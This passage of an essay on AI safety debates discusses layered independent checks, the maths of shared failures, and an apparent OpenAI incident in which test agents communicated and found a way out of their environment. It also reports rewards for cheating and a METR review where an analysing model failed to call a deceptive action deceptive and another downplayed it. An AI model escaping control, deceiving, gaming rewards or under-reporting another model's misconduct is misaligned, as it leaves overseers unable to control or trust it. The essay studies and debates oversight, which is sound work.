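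In 2026 he offered a more practical proposal, which Existential Hope's *The best AI future nobody is talking about* describes as an approach to AI safety inspired by multi-factor authentication. This method asks for a password and then a second proof, such as a code from the user's phone. It works because the two proofs fail in different ways, and a thief who guesses the password still does not have the phone. Applied to AI, the principle would be that no single check could approve a dangerous action.

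The mathematics shows where such a scheme is strong and where it is weak. If each of *n* checks misses a dangerous action with probability *m*, and there is a probability *s* that one common fault defeats them all, the chance that the action gets through is

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and share no fault, one dangerous action in a thousand gets through. If there is a 2% chance that a shared fault defeats all the checks, 21 in a thousand get through, and a fourth check hardly helps. OpenAI's test environment had a shared fault, because the service that supplied the agents with software also let them communicate and gave them a way out. The company now says it needs multiple independent controls, which is close to Lanier's principle.

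Independent checks are hard to arrange when AI systems do the checking. METR had too many transcripts to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, to analyse them. METR found that one analysing agent had not said explicitly that a deceptive action was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review that action, suggested that the first had exaggerated it. METR saw no evidence that either agent meant to mislead. A different company's model, or a person, would be less likely to miss the same things.

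Boran reports Lanier's claim that security gets easier once developers look for the people inside a model. That is only half true of this attack, which no one's writing in the training data explains very well. When OpenAI looked, it found a record of rewards for cheating, so the people who mattered were those who had set the tasks and the scoring.

### Whether fear of takeover distracts from present harms

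In 2014 Lanier regarded talk of rogue algorithms as a distraction from the people who would build and use dangerous machines. Many critics have since argued more broadly that fear of a takeover draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments, fixing the design and analysis before collecting data, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about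 catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. Under every kind of headline, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments were large enough to make this informative. They averaged 3,600 participants each, and even a comparison between groups of 900 would usually detect a shift as small as about 0.13 standard deviations. Hoes does not seem to have wanted the result for its own sake. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that welcomes the finding, complains that she called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced it.

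But people answering a survey can worry about everything at once, whereas a legislature has a limited number of hearing days and a foundation has a limited budget. The critics' claim is largely about those institutions, and the experiments leave that part untested. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a little evidence against it, because the law regulates software that screens job applicants and assesses credit and also places duties on the makers of the most powerful general models.

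Warnings of extinction may not crowd out other worries, but there is better support for the weaker complaint that they may be a poor way of getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that messages about nearby harms, such as losing a job, raise concern more than warnings of extinction do. They work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, and they argue that these warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation.

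The Hugging Face break-in was both a present harm to a company and the kind of event that people who fear losing control of AI had been predicting.

### Safety research and central control

In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues objected to safety research itself, arguing that when it assumes a small group will control a very powerful system, it helps strengthen that control. A method for making a system obey its owner is most useful to the owner, and it makes building the system look more responsible. Weyl had earlier made the same point by comparing AI alignment to the search for a well-behaved dictator.

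Safety researchers reasonably reply that a system that ignores its instructions is dangerous whoever owns it, even a cooperative or a city council. The problem in July was that OpenAI had too little control over its agents, and spreading them among a hundred owners would have given them a hundred places to escape from. Some safety work also limits the owners directly. For example, METR's staff went into OpenAI to find out what had happened and published a report that must have been unwelcome there.

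The terms of METR's investigation still partly support the objection. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, including one that OpenAI added, supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing, and kept the right to redact. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that, while drafting, its judgement was influenced by not wanting to discourage them from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings. METR had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had closed off even to its own researchers. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

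In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. The board aims to prevent future accidents and leaves blame to the courts, and by law its reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages. One of the LessWrong commenters wanted similar access for AI incidents, with a law compelling companies to grant it when an incident is severe enough. Such a law would give safety researchers authority that doesn't come from the companies they study.
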